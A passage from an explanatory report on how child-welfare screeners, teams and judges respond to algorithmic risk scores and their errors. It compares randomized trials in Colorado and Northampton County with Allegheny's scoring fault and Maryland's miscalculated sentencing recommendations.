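The researchers also found no significant relationship between the score and the decision. The coefficient was −0.02 with a standard error of 0.04, which gives a 95 percent interval from about −0.10 to 0.06. In Allegheny, each extra point on the score raised the log-odds of investigation by about 0.06, which is at the upper edge of that interval. The Douglas County sample is therefore too small to show clearly that its teams followed the score less than Allegheny's screeners did.

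Transcripts also leave out any influence that nobody mentions aloud, and these teams knew researchers would study the recordings. Three of the four researchers separately analyzed the county's randomized trial. In that larger sample, teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases and no less likely to close low-risk ones, which fits the direction of the two changed decisions.

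### Better outcomes without following the score

The trial by Grimon and Mills suggests that the tool can be useful even if staff rarely change a decision because of the score. It ran in another, larger Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals.

The researchers randomized access to the score by household, and a family kept its assignment if someone reported it again. Teams of about five people heard the full allegation and then looked the referral up in the tool, which displayed a score only for families in one group. Teams did not have to use the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see one.

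Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records from the whole state, which are a more independent test than the agency outcomes used in most Allegheny studies. They combined six kinds of visit into an index:

- emergency, urgent and trauma admissions
- admissions with an injury
- emergency visits that ordinary care could have prevented
- visits related to drugs or alcohol
- visits with a diagnosis of maltreatment
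- visits for assault or self-harm

The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams could see the score (p = 0.046). For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial had an index 0.46 standard deviations higher than other children. Injury admissions fell by 21 percent, from 0.17 per child to about 0.13, but this was just short of significant at the 5 percent level (p = 0.068). The other five measures also fell, but none significantly.

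Yet teams with the score did not investigate more families overall, or more of the high-scoring families, than teams without it. The investigation rate was about 30 percent and hardly varied with the score in either group.

Teams can help more children without following the score if they choose better among families with similar scores. Suppose ten families score 18 and the team can investigate three of them. Without the score, the team spends most of its time piecing together long histories and picks the three families with the longest ones, including two that an investigator visited last month. With the score, the team knows at once that all ten have troubled histories, so it asks what has changed. Its three picks include a family in which a parent's violent former partner has just moved back in. The team investigates three of the ten families either way, so a chart of decisions by score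 would show no effect.

Two results support this explanation. Children whose referrals the teams closed had a harm index 0.06 standard deviations lower when the score was available, although the estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level. Whether a team saw a score was random, and closed referrals were not investigated in either group, so the difference probably came from which referrals the teams chose to close. When teams had scores, investigators also found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited, compared with 6 percent when teams had none.

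When the teams had a score, their notes were also 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4 points more likely to include words about timing, such as "new" or "prior." The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, including those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

A high score also doesn't mean that another visit would help. Among children with the highest scores, 30 percent had been through an investigation in the previous year. Grimon and Mills suggest that teams considered how much good a visit would do as well as how much risk the child faced. They also estimate that teams using their own judgment probably did better than they would have if the county had required investigations above a certain score. No family in the trial faced such a rule, so this result is a calculation, but it counts against Allegheny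 County's view that too many overrides are a problem in themselves.

The findings are promising but not settled. In January 2025, Grimon and Mills estimated a 29 percent fall in child injuries, which they revised to 21 percent in their February 2026 version, still a working paper. In an earlier draft, they also reported that the tool slightly weakened the link between scores and investigations. They withdrew that result after finding that 544 children in the sample had gone through overflow meetings where nobody used the tool. The trial was too small to detect even large effects on removals, and it is part of a research program led by two of the AFST's developers.

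### Studies in which the score moved decisions

Staff in Northampton County responded more like Allegheny's. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomized evaluation of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors who received a score with the usual case records placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and provided them with more services. Decisions about lower-risk children changed little. People later made fewer maltreatment reports about the children whose supervisors had a score. Some of that drop could reflect the extra placements, since children in foster care no longer live with the parents whom a neighbor or teacher might report.

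The legal threshold for an investigation may partly explain the contrast with Colorado. A Colorado team can't investigate a family with a score of 20 if the allegation doesn't meet the state's definition of abuse or neglect, however worrying the history is. The supervisors in Northampton County were deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny, and a family's history may matter more to that decision. They also received the score individually, with no team to persuade them not to follow it.

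In another large western county, the score mainly changed decisions on low-risk referrals. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, compared morning sessions, when teams could see the score, with afternoon sessions, when a technical limitation prevented it. They analyzed about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, each covering one person on one referral. With the score available, teams investigated fewer low-risk referrals and sent more of the remaining cases to a less intrusive assessment. Decisions on higher-risk referrals did not change.

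Those effects were modest and faded over time, as did part of the early gain in Allegheny's screen-in accuracy. Vaithianathan led the team that built the AFST, so the finding of a weak effect does not favor the developers.

Eiermann (2024) also found a small effect. The study covered 121 counties in eight states and found that using predictive tools during investigations reduced confirmed maltreatment by about 1 percent. Large changes in opposite directions could cancel out in a county average like this, and the study concerns a later stage than hotline screening.

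Across these studies, the score sometimes changed decisions about high-risk families, sometimes about low-risk ones and sometimes about neither. In Allegheny, investigations of flag-level referrals increased and investigations of other referrals decreased. A similar score alone is no reason to expect the same shift at another agency.

### Judges with miscalculated recommendations

The closest parallel to the scoring fault comes from criminal sentencing. In Maryland's circuit courts, court professionals fill in a worksheet that turns the facts of a case into a recommended sentence, which the judge may ignore. *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* (Bushway, Owens and Piehl, 2012) found cases in which the recommendation did not match the facts because someone had made a mistake.

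These errors have two advantages over Allegheny's. The guidelines are fixed rules, so a miscalculated recommendation is wrong, whereas a recalculated AFST score is still an estimate. The errors also appear to have been unrelated to what the judge wanted, while Allegheny's fault was more likely to lower the scores of families with long histories.

In violent crime cases, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low but discounted those that were mistakenly high. Screeners did nearly the reverse. They investigated families with mistakenly low scores more often than similar families with correct scores, and mistakenly high scores may have led to a few extra investigations.

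One explanation is that people accept errors more readily when the errors support what they already want to do. A judge who thinks the guidelines are harsh may welcome a low recommendation. A screener who dreads missing a child in danger will look for reasons to distrust a low score but has less reason to question a high one. If this is right, an error is most dangerous when it supports what staff are inclined to do, and an agency would need to know that inclination before deciding which errors to worry about.

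The contrast may also come partly from the data, because Allegheny's underscored families were probably more troubled than their assessed scores indicated. If Allegheny's errors had been as unrelated to the cases as Maryland's seem to be, its screeners' decisions might have looked more like the judges'.

Familiarity with the type of case also seems to matter. Judges did not show this asymmetry for property and drug offenses, which are simpler and more common. The court professionals made fewer mistakes on common offenses, and those who filled in more worksheets made fewer mistakes overall. In Allegheny, however, junior screeners compensated for low scores about as well as senior ones.

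Bushway and colleagues found that the guidelines had only a small net effect on time served, because parole boards offset much of their remaining influence. Child welfare has a similar check when a high score leads to an unnecessary investigation, since the investigator can close the case after a visit. But if a low score leads staff to close a call, no investigator sees the family unless someone reports it again.

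### How the settings differ

| | Allegheny hotline | Douglas County teams | Colorado trial | Maryland courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to records | Full, through ClientView | Child-welfare and court records | Nearly everything the model used | Facts of the case |
| Time per case | 25 to 60 minutes | 12 minutes on average | Under 15 minutes for about three in four | No comparable figure |
| Cost of disagreeing | Supervisor's approval and written reasons to close a flagged referral | No formal cost | No formal cost | Guidelines are advisory |
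| Who decides | Screener and supervisor | Team, by consensus | Team, unanimously | One judge |
| Errors | Not random | None studied; access to the score randomized | None studied; access to the score randomized | Apparently unrelated to judges' preferences |

All three child-welfare agencies in the table gave staff a way to check the score against the records. This may be the most important condition for compensating for errors, and not every agency meets it. Saxena and Guha spent two years observing an agency where caseworkers collected the information about families and entered it into the algorithms themselves. A caseworker's mistake there can end up in both the file and the score, and comparing the two won't reveal it. Allegheny's screeners could catch errors this way because the fault happened to corrupt the queries but not the records.

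Time pressure is a less convincing explanation for the differences. Douglas County's teams had at most about half as much time as Allegheny's screeners, yet they rarely changed a decision to match the score. Working in a group may have made them less likely to change, since anyone who wanted to follow a surprising score had to persuade colleagues who had just agreed on something else. It probably also mattered that the teams agreed on a decision before they saw the score, whereas Allegheny's screeners had usually formed an impression by then but had not stated a decision aloud.

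Only Allegheny made it formally harder to disagree with the tool, and screening decisions there changed more at high scores than in either Colorado county. This is consistent with the idea that a default changes behavior more than a score alone. But the agencies also differ in their laws, staffing and procedures, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the default. A trial could isolate it by showing every team the score but giving only some teams a default.

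### One score per call and a ranked queue

In all of these settings, people consider a case and see a number or recommendation for it. Many predictive systems could instead queue cases from highest score to lowest. The Allegheny evidence concerns how people anchor on a number and respond to a default, and it doesn't transfer easily to how they respond to a case's position in a queue.

Suppose an office receives 50 written reports a day and has time to read 40. A family that should be tenth in the queue falls to 45th because false zeros have lowered its score. Nobody opens the file and sees the earlier removals, so even staff who are excellent at recognizing wrong scores would miss this family. At Allegheny's hotline, by contrast, a screener would have spoken to the caller and could have read the file before the score appeared.

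A score that is too high is easier to correct in a queue. If a family belongs at 45th but appears tenth, someone reads the report, sees that it is minor and closes it. This takes a few minutes and may displace another family from the 40. An office that relied on the Allegheny findings could therefore expect its staff to catch scores that are too low, even though staff using a queue would not see those reports.

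Allegheny briefly had this problem in late 2017, when its screeners sorted reports into piles. The screeners had set the order by their own judgment and the score revealed the mistake, but the delay came from the position in the pile.

To study queues, researchers would have to vary a case's position without changing its displayed score, and record whether anyone opened the case and how carefully they read it. The Northampton County trial comes closest to such a study because it concerned which cases should get closer scrutiny, but supervisors there received the score together with each case's records.
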